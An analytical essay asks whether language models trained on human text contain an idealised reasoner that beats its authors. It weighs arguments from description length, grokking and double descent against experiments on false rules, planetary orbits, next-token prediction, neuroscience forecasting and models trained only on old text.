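A network that passed all three tests would contain a shared reasoner better than the people who wrote its training text, and something that limits its answers. The network could still be van Merwijk and Skalse's meta-reasoner or psychologist, and fine-tuning could make either of those superhuman too. To distinguish an idealised reasoner with constraints from these two alternatives, a researcher would also have to find out whether the network has memorised each group's errors or derives them from information about the writer.

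## Is one reasoner plus exceptions the simplest description of human text?

Van Merwijk suggested that an idealised reasoner with constraints is the simplest way to represent text by many people, but he didn't spell out why a network would end up with it. The argument seems to need three premises:

- Training favours networks that amount to short descriptions of the text.
- Texts by different people have a lot in common, and a short description states the common part only once.
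- The cheapest common part is an ideal reasoner, with each group's errors stored as departures from it.

If all three premises are true, a large enough network should contain an ideal reasoner. The premise that texts have a lot in common is hard to doubt, since nuns and roulette players use the same grammar and numbers. The other two are much less certain.

### Counting the bits

The description length of data D under a model M is L(M) + L(D|M), the number of bits needed to state the model plus the number needed to state how the data depart from it. Under the minimum description length principle, a learner chooses the model that minimises this sum.

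The second term is the training loss in different units. An efficient code uses about −log₂ p bits to record an event that the model gave probability p. The best possible loss on the sentence about Australia's capital was 0.90 with natural logarithms, or about 1.30 bits per sentence. The first term, the length of the model itself, is not part of the loss, so if training favours short models, something other than the loss must be the cause. Possible causes include weight decay, a common addition to training that pulls every parameter towards zero, and the way training searches through possible networks.

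This example uses invented numbers. Suppose the text comes from 1,000 groups of authors, and three descriptions predict it equally well, so only the length of the model matters.

| Description | Bits for the shared core | Bits per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model of each group | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 million |
| An ideal reasoner with constraints | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 11 million |
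| A typical human with departures | 1,100,000 | 5,000 | 6.1 million |

Both descriptions with a shared core are far shorter than the separate models, and the one built on a typical human is shorter than the one built on an ideal reasoner. The typical human's core is 10% longer because it includes the mistakes that most people make, but each group then needs only half as many bits, because real groups are closer to a typical human than to an ideal one. The ideal reasoner would give the shorter description if its constraints took fewer than 5,100 bits per group, or if there were fewer than 20 groups. More diverse text favours the typical human, because every further group adds another 5,000 bits to the ideal reasoner's disadvantage.

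A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the mistakes most people make need storing only once. Suppose one shared constraint of 100,000 bits covers them. The ideal reasoner, this constraint and 5,000 bits per group then total 6.1 million bits, the same as the description that starts from the typical human. Description length therefore gives no reason to prefer either one, which is another form of the problem of telling a reasoner from a bias.

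The tie depends on whether describing common errors separately from good reasoning adds much length. Cohen and Hutter's argument on a different question, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, suggests that it might. They consider a predictor that explains human behaviour as a broadcast by intelligent beings who have chosen to imitate it, and reply that a model that generates the behaviour directly is simpler than one that also includes the beings. By the same reasoning, a core that makes common human mistakes directly might be shorter than one that works out the right answer and then replaces it with a mistake. This wouldn't apply if the model had to work out the right answer anyway, for instance to predict what an expert would write.

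Groups can also share departures from the core. In the latent-space account from *what kinds of algorithms do multi human imitators learn*, a few coordinates describe each type of author. Suppose 50 traits, such as religiosity or training in statistics, account for all the differences between groups. Describing what each trait does takes 20,000 bits, and recording each group's position on all 50 takes 400 bits. With the typical human as the core, the total falls to 2.5 million bits. An ideal core with the shared constraint again gives the same total. So in this example, compression strongly favours describing authors with shared traits, but it doesn't favour either core over the other.

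Whether a constraint shortens the total description also depends on how much text the group has written. A constraint that takes 10,000 bits to describe and saves half a bit per sentence shortens it only if the group has written more than 20,000 sentences. Groups that write little would get no constraint of their own, and the model would predict their text as if it came from the core or some larger group. Van Merwijk assumes infinite data, in which case every constraint eventually saves more bits than it takes to describe.

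Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Inductive biases stick around* that a preference for short models continues to matter for very large models and datasets. If so, it could matter here even though the difference between 11 million and 6.1 million bits is tiny next to trillions of tokens of text. He must be right about descriptions that make the same forecasts, because no amount of text can distinguish them. The simplicity argument therefore depends heavily on what kind of simplicity training favours.

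### A rule and a table of wrong labels

The idea of a core plus exceptions comes from research on double descent. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained networks of different sizes to translate sentences and classify images, some of which had wrong labels. As the number of parameters grew, the error on new examples fell, then rose, then fell again. It peaked around the size at which a network could only just fit all its training examples.

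The conjecture that van Merwijk borrowed is that a network well beyond this size stores the simplest rule for the correctly labelled data alongside a lookup table for the wrong labels. A network that can only just fit the data has to distort its rule to accommodate each wrong label, while a larger one has room to store the wrong labels separately. In *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”*, Hubinger suggests that the improvement comes from training favouring simple, fast networks among those that fit the data perfectly. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) describes two main alternative explanations that came out of work on linear models.

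A commenter on van Merwijk's post objected that if large networks add a table of exceptions to a simple rule, the smaller network at the first low point in the error should have the rule without the exceptions. That smaller network should then be the more intelligent one. For language models, this implies that some early, small model should have reasoned better than its successors, which clearly didn't happen.

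One possible answer is that the smaller network never had the simple rule because it had room only for a rough approximation, such as a few local heuristics. This fits Hubinger's suspicion that larger models would be simpler than smaller ones if we could count only their "essential complexity" and ignore the noise in their parameters. With this answer the analogy still holds, but the first premise becomes harder to check. Nobody can measure essential complexity in a large language model, so we can't tell whether a larger model has a simpler core.

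An experiment on arithmetic gives better support for the idea that networks can store a rule and its exceptions separately. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add two numbers modulo 97, keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 97, so 60 + 50 gives 13. In their main example, they trained on half of all possible pairs and replaced 35% of the training answers with random numbers.

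Without any pressure towards simplicity, the network reproduced almost all the training answers, including the random ones, and also gave correct answers to nearly all the pairs it had never seen. Doshi and colleagues found the neurons responsible for each. Earlier work had shown that networks solve this task using weights that rise and fall periodically as the input number increases, so the researchers scored every neuron by how periodic its weights were. The scores fell into two clusters. When they deleted neurons starting with the least periodic, the network stopped reproducing the random answers but still added correctly. When they started with the most periodic, it lost the ability to add but still reproduced the random answers.

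With weight decay added, the network's accuracy on its own training answers levelled off near 65%, while its accuracy on unseen pairs was 100%. It gave the correct sums even for training examples labelled with wrong ones. It first went through grokking, a jump to good performance on new examples that can happen long after a network has memorised its training data (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022, *Grokking*). It then unlearned the random answers it had memorised.

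This is close to what the hypothesis describes, since the network contains a correct rule and separately stored errors, and deleting the errors leaves the rule intact. But the errors were random, so the correct rule was the only pattern available for the core. Each wrong answer could be any of 97 numbers, so recording one takes about 6.6 bits, and no rule can shorten the list of errors. With too many random answers or too few examples, the network memorised every example and did not learn to add.

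Human errors can recur across different situations. A roulette player who thinks black is due after a run of red will make the same mistake about coins. A network can represent that belief once and apply it everywhere, so weight decay is much less likely to remove it than to remove an isolated exception.

### Random errors and consistent errors

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) compared the two kinds of error directly by training language models from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, solving equations and differentiation. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the text, the wrong solutions contained random errors, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11. In the other, they consistently followed a false rule for each type of problem, such as expanding a(b + c) as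 ab + c.

A common way to score such models is to compare the probability of the correct solution with that of one wrong solution. Krestnikov shows that this can make a model seem to favour the truth when it doesn't. Suppose half the solutions in the training text are correct and the rest are split equally among four wrong ones. A model that reproduces these frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each wrong one 12.5%. The correct solution is more probable in every comparison, even though the wrong ones together have the same probability.

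He therefore adds up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the error generator could have produced:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σᵢ P(falseᵢ))

A model that reproduces the training frequencies has a share of exactly 50%, however many forms the errors take. The table gives his results as percentages. The last column needs no correction for multiple errors, because a false rule produces only one wrong solution per problem.

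| Parameters | Random errors: comparisons won | Random errors: share against the one error in the text | Random errors: share against all possible errors | Consistent errors: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7 | 65.5 | 18.6 | 43.5 |
| 12 million | 84.1 | 76.0 | 31.6 | 45.8 |
| 26 million | 89.2 | 80.3 | 44.1 | 46.4 |
| 86 million | 87.4 | 77.6 | 59.0 | 48.8 |

When the errors were random, the largest of these models gave correct solutions a share of probability 9 percentage points above their frequency in the text. The two methods based on only one error put this excess at 28 and 37 points, three to four times too high. On a second set of problems, a model of the same size gave correct solutions nearly the same share, 59.4%. Small models spread some probability over wrong solutions that never occur in their training text, so their low shares for correct solutions don't show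 that they favoured falsehood. On a related set of problems, a 3.5-million-parameter model trained on text with no errors still gave correct solutions a share of only 64%.

No model favoured correct solutions over consistent errors. The shares are slightly below 50% mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. When Krestnikov used only problems with solutions of equal length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%. He found the same in Wikipedia paragraphs where he had replaced names consistently, such as changing every "France" to "Japan". When consistent errors outnumbered correct solutions by three to two, a 3.5-million-parameter model gave the false solution the higher probability in 72% of pairs.

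When the 86-million-parameter models always wrote their most probable next token, those trained with random errors solved 53% of new problems, and those trained with consistent errors solved 36%. The random errors were divided among many alternatives, so part of this gap may have the same cause as low temperature's advantage for the sentence about Australia.

These results fit the idea that a network leaves out errors it can't compress, but that explanation failed a more direct test by Krestnikov. He trained models on false rules that multiplied two numbers and then added an offset from a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries. If training penalised long descriptions, the correct answer should do better against the longer rules, which have larger tables. At 86 million parameters, its shares were 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3% respectively, so they did not rise with rule length. Krestnikov had claimed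 in the first version of the paper that models favour the truth more strongly as the false alternative gets longer, but he withdrew this claim in the revised version.

The correct answer's share depended on whether the model could predict which wrong answer would appear. Krestnikov used a fixed table of ten offsets for the errors and varied how each offset was chosen. When the choice depended on the last digit of one number in the problem, models could learn the rule, and the correct answer's share fell to about 43% at 474 million parameters, compared with about 55% when the errors were unpredictable. The difference persisted up to 3.08 billion parameters. Krestnikov cautions that the models may simply have been less confident about the arithmetic in the 43% case, since the correct answer was still more probable than the specific wrong answer given by the rule.

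The false rule with a single offset is an unexplained exception. It is as consistent as any other, yet the correct answer's share against it was above 50% at every size, so consistency alone doesn't determine the outcome.

A 50% share for correct solutions is the best possible forecast of this text, which also matters for the idealised-reasoner hypothesis. A model that gives them a 59% share predicts its training data slightly worse than it could. In the limit of infinite model size and data, even the advantage of correct solutions over random errors should presumably disappear. The shares also don't show how a model stores the two rules.

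### What this means for human biases

People's errors are often systematic. Ana, Ben and Cleo all overestimated the number of steps in the tower, and experiments on reasoning keep finding the same mistakes in different people. This supports the hypothesis in one respect, because systematic errors can be stored as constraints in few bits. The short rule "After a run, expect the other outcome" covers roulette, coins and lotteries, and might fit easily within 5,100 bits.

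But it also removes the reason to expect the core to be true. The false rule a(b + c) = ab + c is at least as short as the correct one, so simplicity does not favour the correct rule for the core, just as it did not favour the truth with Canberra and Sydney. Krestnikov's experiments suggest that training will not favour it either.

True beliefs tend to be useful in more places than false ones. Correct probability theory helps a model predict text about insurance, genetics and weather forecasts as well as roulette, while the gambler's fallacy helps only with text by people who believe it. Storing the correct theory may therefore save more bits overall.

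Krestnikov has some evidence for this. He extended the consistently wrong problems with steps that checked the result using another area of mathematics. Models with 3.5 million parameters then gave the correct solution the higher probability in 71% of pairs, compared with 47% without the checks. For models with 86 million parameters, the figures were 61% and 51%. The size of the effect is uncertain because he measured it only by comparing pairs. In another test, he used correct problems from other areas for a quarter of the text, and accuracy on derivatives rose from 35% to 56% of pairs, but it fell again when he raised the proportion to half.

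The correct theory's usefulness for predicting other text could explain why the network stores it, but not why the network would apply it when imitating a gambler. The argument is also weakest for errors that nearly everyone makes, which is where the hypothesis is boldest. If no author's text supplies the correct rule on a topic, the network would have to work it out from what people write about other things.

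### Orbits without Newton's law

Even if a correct rule is by far the shortest description, training may not find it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with planets, whose motion follows a very short law. They simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its forecasts for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions (R² above 0.9999).

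They then fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. If the network had been using the law to predict orbits, it should have needed only a few examples, but its predictions for our solar system were poor after it had seen 1% of the true forces. For a larger set of solar systems, Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for the formula that best fit the network's predictions in each of five random samples. It found a different formula each time. In one sample, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. When the predictions came from a simple model that received the true masses and positions, the program found Newton's law in every sample.

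The network therefore seems to have learned what Vafa and colleagues call "task-specific heuristics". They found something similar in the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always predicted a legal move, but when fine-tuned to reconstruct the board, they often got the pieces wrong. Many of the wrong boards still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones, so the networks had kept track of just enough of the board to do well on the training task.

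This counts against the premise that training finds the shortest description, though perhaps less than it first appears to. These orbits have another short description besides Newton's law. The simulation ignored the planets' pull on each other, so every planet moved in an ellipse, and Kepler's geometric rules can predict its position without using force. The orbit of a small planet around a heavy sun also barely depends on the planet's mass, so the network could not have inferred the force from the orbit alone. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this in the larger experiment by revealing two correct forces from each test system. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, and the formula was again nonsense, but those bodies still move in ellipses, so geometric rules could describe their orbits too.

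The experiment shows most clearly that a model can make near-perfect forecasts without using the explanation a physicist would choose. By analogy, a network could predict both statisticians and gamblers extremely well without a general theory of probability. But human text has an advantage over lists of positions, since it contains Newton's law in words and thousands of worked problems that apply it. Connecting orbits with forces would also help a model much more in predicting human text than in predicting positions.

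### Short to state but slow to run

Description length ignores how long a program takes to run, so an ideal reasoner might be very short but impossibly slow. For example, dividing a number by every smaller number in turn will always find its factors. This method can be stated in one line, but for the product of two 30-digit primes it could need around 10³⁰ divisions. A program that plays perfect chess by examining every possible continuation would also be short, but no computer could finish running it.

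A language model has a fixed amount of computation for each token. The largest of Krestnikov's first four models and Vafa's orbit predictor each have 12 layers, so each processes information in 12 rounds before producing a prediction. Even naming the capital of the country where a novelist was born takes two lookups, first the country and then its capital. The relevant description is therefore the shortest one that the network can run within its fixed number of layers. This fits Hubinger's view that training favours fast networks as well as simple ones.

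Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter models solved 80% of the differentiation problems when trained with random errors, but they never wrote a correct solution to a multi-step arithmetic problem, even though the rules of arithmetic are short. He attributes the failure to the need to carry digits exactly across long numbers.

A model can get more computation by writing out intermediate steps, since each new token gives it another pass through the network. This helps much less in predicting ordinary text, because authors leave out most of their thinking. A mathematician may spend an afternoon working out a line that the network has to predict with one pass per token. The shortest description that can predict such text within that limit is probably a large collection of quick approximations, which takes many more bits than the ideal reasoner it replaces. This collection could easily be better than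 any person at recalling facts or recognising familiar kinds of problem, and still be worse than a patient amateur at a long deduction.

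## Does predicting human text require abilities its authors lack?

The difficulty of the training task might give us a firm reason to expect an ideal reasoner inside a language model, even though simplicity doesn't. If predicting people's text takes more ability than writing it, training will keep rewarding improvement even after a network matches the writers' ability, though a real network won't necessarily keep improving.

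### Why forecasting can be harder than writing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that human intelligence doesn't set a ceiling for systems trained on human text. One of his examples is a web page that lists the product of two primes, followed by the primes. An author can write "8051, 83, 97" by choosing 83 and 97 and multiplying them. The network receives 8051 first, so it has to factor the number to predict the rest.

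Another example uses hash functions, which turn a message into a code that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. An author can easily list codes followed by their messages, but a network could predict the messages only by breaking the hash function. Yudkowsky's point is that predicting a text can take more ability than producing it; he doesn't expect language models to factor large numbers.

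Yudkowsky also argues that a network that reproduces people's errors need not be as error-prone as they are. Cleo's guess of 108 steps was too high because she started from a taller tower and stopped adjusting too early. A friend who knows this habit could predict her guess, or play her on stage and say "108", without being as bad at estimating as she is.

This is right, but the friend only has to know about Cleo's habit and the tower she started from, not how many steps the tower really has. Similarly, to predict an author's error, a network may need to know things about the author that the author doesn't know, and still be no better than the author at the task itself.

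Yudkowsky also points out that people spend hours or days writing some text, such as a rap battle, while training rewards a network for predicting each token immediately. A network that managed this with its fixed computation per token would produce the lines much faster than their author did, but the lines would be no better.

Yudkowsky's view of what such a network contains differs from the idealised-reasoner hypothesis. He imagines someone making up nonsense words, and a mind that has read everything this person ever posted and gives the next nonsense word a probability of 20%. He thinks working out exactly who is speaking is much harder than saying the word. He therefore doubts that the network is mostly a powerful simulator of people with a weaker part that selects the person. In van Merwijk's hypothesis, the reasoner does the difficult work, so Yudkowsky's view is closer to the idea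 of a meta-reasoner.

The most disputed claim in the post is that the training task is harder than being an actual human. Several reviewers objected that this compares a task with a level of performance. Human tasks can also be done at above human level, since a more intelligent person could do them better. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes a neuroscience theory that the brain also learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input. Predicting this input perfectly would take far more than human intelligence, yet people who spend their whole lives on the task still have only human intelligence.

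In a comment, Yudkowsky accepted a weaker reading of the sentence, that the training task keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level. This seems correct, and it is enough to answer the people he was arguing with. But if the theory about the brain is right, the weaker claim guarantees little, because a learner's own limits can stop it from improving even when the task would still reward improvement.

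### Text that records more than its authors

Some text depends on things that no person decided. There is a related argument on LessWrong about chess. Suppose the internet contains many games between copies of Stockfish, a program that plays far better than any human. People posted the games but didn't choose the moves. A network that could play as well as Stockfish would predict those moves better than one that played like a strong human, so it would have a lower loss. The argument's conclusion is that a perfect model of the text would have to model everything that influenced it, not only people.

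Yudkowsky mentions news stories and the results sections of scientific papers, whose authors report what happened but may not have been able to predict it. He credits a similar thought to Ilya Sutskever. In an interview with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), Sutskever called text "a projection of the world". He argued that to compress the statistical patterns in text very well, a network has to learn some representation of the process that produced the text.

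The chess example and the scientific example support different conclusions. A network that learned to play like Stockfish would beat the best person in nearly every position, so it would be superhuman in the super-strong sense. But it would be copying a superhuman source. It might also use this skill only when predicting engine games, whereas an idealised reasoner would work out the best move even when imitating a beginner.

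Predicting scientific results is more interesting because nobody knew them before the experiment. If a network predicts them better than scientists can, it has learned something from the literature that no author stated.

### Extrapolating to a wiser person

Sutskever made a bolder claim in Dwarkesh Patel's March 2023 podcast interview, *Ilya Sutskever*. Patel asked whether next-token prediction could only match human performance. Sutskever replied that one could ask a good enough network what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Such a person may not exist, he said, but the network might be able to extrapolate from ordinary people. To predict them well, it would have to learn how their thoughts, feelings and ideas lead to their actions, and it could then apply this to a new combination of characteristics. He thought this would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty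 decent degree".

This could go wrong in the tower example. Suppose Ben guessed 114 steps after one minute of thought, Cleo guessed 108 after two, and Ana guessed 102 after three. Each extra minute lowers the guess by six, so a straight line predicts that an even more careful person, who thinks for four minutes, will guess 96. The true number is 100, so that guess would be off by four steps, twice Ana's error.

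The network could avoid overshooting if its training text gave the true heights of many other towers. It could then learn that guesses level off near the true height as people guess more carefully. Sutskever's proposal therefore seems most plausible where the training text shows people of varying ability and gives many correct answers. It is less plausible for a theorem that nobody has proved, because knowing that wiser people write better proofs doesn't supply the missing step.

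It is also somewhat unclear what the network would be extrapolating. Most of the great sages and geniuses in the training text are characters invented by ordinary authors, so a network that predicts text well might continue a description of a very wise person with a novelist's idea of wisdom.

According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever later described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expected another age of research from 2026. Presumably he no longer thought that scaling up the same training would be enough.

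### From a perfect forecast to a trained network

All these arguments describe what a perfect forecaster would need. To conclude that a real network will acquire the same abilities, one has to assume that they would lower its loss, that the network has enough capacity for them and that training would produce them.

A network can fail to predict a word because it lacks information or because it lacks computation. *When Is Next-Token Prediction Useful?* (2026) points out that what people write depends on facts, events, intentions and goals that aren't in the preceding text. If a newspaper reports that a coin landed heads, no amount of intelligence would have helped to predict the result. The number 8051 completely determines its prime factors, but a network that can't factor it has to treat them as though they were random. Training can produce an ability only where the context contains enough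 information and the network can process it in time.

Learning such an ability may barely reduce the training loss. Suppose one token in a million records a chess engine's move, and learning to play better would reduce the loss on those tokens by one bit. The average loss over all the text would fall by a millionth of a bit. Learning a punctuation habit that reduces the loss on every token by a thousandth of a bit would lower the average 1,000 times as much. A larger network trained for longer has more room for rare skills, so the argument is stronger for van Merwijk's limit of infinite size and data than for any particular model.

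Even perfect prediction may not require the ability that the task seems to call for. Vafa and colleagues' network predicted planetary positions almost perfectly without using Newton's law of gravity. Much of the possible improvement in predicting human text comes from knowing how people phrase things.

*Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well language models represent the past, shows how strongly style can affect the probabilities a model assigns. The researchers measured which of several answers each model gave the highest probability. Models trained mainly on modern text sometimes did worse than random guessing when the answers were long, because they could assign a higher probability to a wrong answer in modern wording than to an authentic one in old-fashioned wording. A model trained on old text scored highest. A low loss on a passage can therefore reflect knowledge of its style, its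 subject or both.

### People and models guess the next token

If text prediction is so demanding, people should be bad at it. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, tested this by comparing people with models that are now very old. In their first experiment, 60 people read random passages from the web and guessed each next token, seeing the correct one after every guess. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time.

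GPT-3, the largest model tested, was right 56% of the time on the same text. Even the smallest, with 125 million parameters, did better than every player. Practice didn't help much. The seven people who guessed more than 500 tokens each, which took about five hours, were right 26% to 32% of the time.

Part of the gap may come from how text is split into tokens, since a person who expects the right word might still not know how the program splits it. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the models' lead shrank considerably. But this filter also removes many rare names, which models may predict better than people do, so it is unclear how much of the change is due to token splitting.

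Models learn to assign a probability to every possible token, not just to guess the likeliest one, so the second experiment estimated people's perplexity. Perplexity is the loss expressed as the number of equally likely options that would leave a forecaster just as uncertain. The best possible forecast of the sentence about Australia's capital has a perplexity of about 2.5. Nobody can state a probability for each of 50,000 possible tokens, so the researchers showed 54 people pairs of tokens, one from the real text and one generated by GPT-2, an older model. Participants rated how likely a given token was to be the real one, choosing from eleven probabilities between 1% and 99%. From 1,640 of these judgements, the researchers estimated that people had a higher perplexity than the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters.

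That estimate is rough. It is based on only 120 passages, some participants found the scoring hard to understand, and the researchers think part of the deficit exists because people are bad at stating calibrated probabilities. The first experiment is more convincing.

Cunningham's senses of "superhuman" apply here only to the skill of forecasting text. Beating every player in the first experiment is superhuman in the strong sense. An earlier study, cited by Shlegeris and colleagues, provides some evidence for the medium sense. In that study, the combined guesses of 50 people predicted 28% of a podcast's words, while GPT-2 predicted 36%. The game can't show super-strong performance, because the players worked through different random passages and nobody compared the model with the best human guess at each token.

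GPT-2 was already better than people at predicting text but worse at writing coherent text, which weakens the argument that learning to make difficult predictions leads to superior reasoning. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while predicting text requires weighing all the plausible ones and spending effort on details that readers would never notice. Predicting some passages also requires more background knowledge than a person can remember. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models' broader knowledge may confound the comparison with people, and that models that predict text better than people may still be bad at planning.

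A network can predict text better than people can mostly through its knowledge of facts and style. Its superhuman prediction therefore isn't evidence that it reasons better than people, though larger networks may learn more than facts and style.

### Forecasting the results of experiments

Predicting the results of new experiments is a better test, because a model can't get the answer as easily from style or memory. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, a test built from summaries of papers published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Neuroscientists altered each summary so that it reported a different result, for example by changing "decreases" to "increases" or swapping the roles of two brain regions. They kept the background and methods the same and tried to keep the altered version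 coherent.

Fifteen language models and 171 neuroscientists had to identify the real version in a set of 200 cases, though each neuroscientist judged only some of them. A model's choice was the version with the lower perplexity. The models were right 81.4% of the time on average and the neuroscientists 63.4%, where random guessing would give 50%. Every model beat the human average. Counting only answers from people whose self-rated expertise on a case was in the top fifth raised the human average to 66.2%.

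Luo and colleagues checked in several ways whether the models had memorised the test papers. The models did no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones, although the earlier papers were more likely to have appeared online in draft. A statistical test for memorised passages found no sign that the models had memorised the summaries, though it did detect the Gettysburg Address. They also trained a fairly small model from scratch on published neuroscience, leaving out the test papers and all preprints, and report that it too did better than the experts.

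The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences that differed, and worse when the surrounding sentences came from other papers in the same subfield. Their forecasts therefore depended on how a study's background and methods fitted its result, not just on how the result was worded.

That isn't quite the same as predicting an experiment in advance, because scientists write a summary after they know the result and may choose background that leads up to it. The neuroscientists in the study had the same hints, but a model trained on millions of papers could be better at using them. For example, it might have learned that authors who open with a particular theory usually report support for it. This would still be a real skill, but it would partly be skill at predicting how scientists write.

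The models' score of 81.4% clearly beats the average expert, so they are superhuman in the weak sense. The result doesn't establish the medium sense, because a majority vote of experts might do as well. If experts' errors were independent and all the cases were equally hard, a vote of 11 experts would be right about 82% of the time. Real experts share some mistakes, so a vote would probably help less than that. The result doesn't establish the strong or super-strong senses either, because it compares the models with average experts and not with the best ones.

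A follow-up, *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge* (2024), compared several versions of GPT-2 with the same 171 experts, including versions trained only on neuroscience. The claim in its title is only that such training can match experts. The small neuroscience-only models are the most informative part for the idealised-reasoner hypothesis, because they suggest that this kind of success requires a good summary of one field's literature but no general reasoner.

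Luo and colleagues suspect that neuroscience results depend on many noisy signals from different subfields, and that step-by-step reasoning wouldn't help to predict them. They expect less benefit in subjects that rely on logical deduction, such as mathematics. Different cases also tended to be difficult for models and people. The correlation between which cases were difficult for a model and which were difficult for the experts averaged only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between two models. This fits with the models using patterns that people don't, but it can't show whether those patterns concern brains or the habits of people who write about brains.

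Another follow-up, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), trained models on scientific text in reverse order, and these also excelled on BrainBench. It concludes that language models are general machines for learning patterns, whether or not the patterns follow the structure of human language. This seems reasonable, though the finding is less strange than it sounds, because the probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones already read. A perfect forecaster would get the same product in either direction. A model can therefore pick the likelier summary without moving from methods to results as a scientist would.

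### Models that know nothing after a certain date

Researchers can test whether a model makes discoveries by training it only on text from before some date and checking whether it arrives at ideas that people published later. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a survey of this work, notes that telling a modern model to forget later knowledge doesn't reliably remove it, especially where the later facts are related to the question only through cause and effect. A model given such instructions may therefore seem to anticipate an idea that it has already read.

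In *Introducing talkie* (2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford describe a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They mention that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. They also suggest testing models on later inventions, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. They propose these tests but report no results.

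They do report the model's surprise at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*, measured in bits of loss per byte of text so that longer descriptions wouldn't count for more. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rise for a model whose training text ends in 1913, using 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines. A modern model showed no comparable rise. These results suggest that the cut-off dates mostly kept later text out of the training data. They aren't evidence of foresight, because we would expect the same rise from a model that has learned about the past and can't predict the future.

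The closest Levine and colleagues' models came to a discovery was writing some very simple programs. The researchers showed them examples in Python, which didn't exist until decades after 1930, and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. In one problem, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet. The model produced the decoding function by changing a plus sign in that code to a minus sign.

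All the correct programs were either one line long or small changes to an example. The success rate rose slowly with model size but remained far below that of similar models trained on web text. These results show that a model can extend what it learned from old text to a kind of text that none of the original authors had seen, at least when the prompt supplies most of the answer. They aren't superhuman in any of Cunningham's senses.

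These models are probably too weak for their failures to count against the hypothesis. On an easy set of school science questions, the 1913 model scored 43%, talkie 56%, and a smaller modern model 77%. On a harder set, the 1913 model scored 28%, barely above the roughly 25% expected from guessing, so nobody would expect it to find general relativity. The low scores are partly due to poor transcription of the training text. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, training on old texts transcribed by conventional scanning software gave only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions. They estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which would allow a fairer test.

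A success would also be hard to interpret if the training data included later text. An earlier version of talkie with 7 billion parameters could name the American president of 1936 and some of the laws he signed. The larger version has learned that Germany was divided after the Second World War. Filters miss some later text because old books often contain modern introductions or footnotes, and libraries record some publication dates wrongly.

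Michael Hla's GPT-1900 has a stricter version meant for discovery. According to its model card, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard base model includes some data from after 1900, but this version starts from a base model without that data and continues training on physics texts from before 1900. Its later training includes reinforcement learning aimed at discovery. If this model produced something like quantum theory, researchers would still have to find out whether the idea came from predicting old physics texts or from rewards designed by people who know modern physics.

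## How can an imitator beat its sources without an idealised reasoner?

Psychologists have found that a crude copy of an expert can outperform the expert. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) studied 29 clinical psychologists who had each judged whether 861 patients seemed more psychotic or neurotic, rating them using only the patients' scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted an equation that predicted the ratings from a weighted sum of the 11 scores. He then compared both the ratings and the predictions with the patients' actual diagnoses.

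The equations had no access to the diagnoses, yet 86% of them were more accurate than the psychologist they imitated. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the typical equation's predictions. When Goldberg fitted the equations to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons. Researchers call this technique judgmental bootstrapping.

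### Why the equations did better

A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same scores differently on different days, while an equation always gives the same prediction. But the equation also leaves out any valid insight that isn't a weighted sum, such as noticing that a high score on one scale matters only when another score is low. Goldberg used a formula that separates the two effects:

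psychologist's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

equation's accuracy = G × Rₑ

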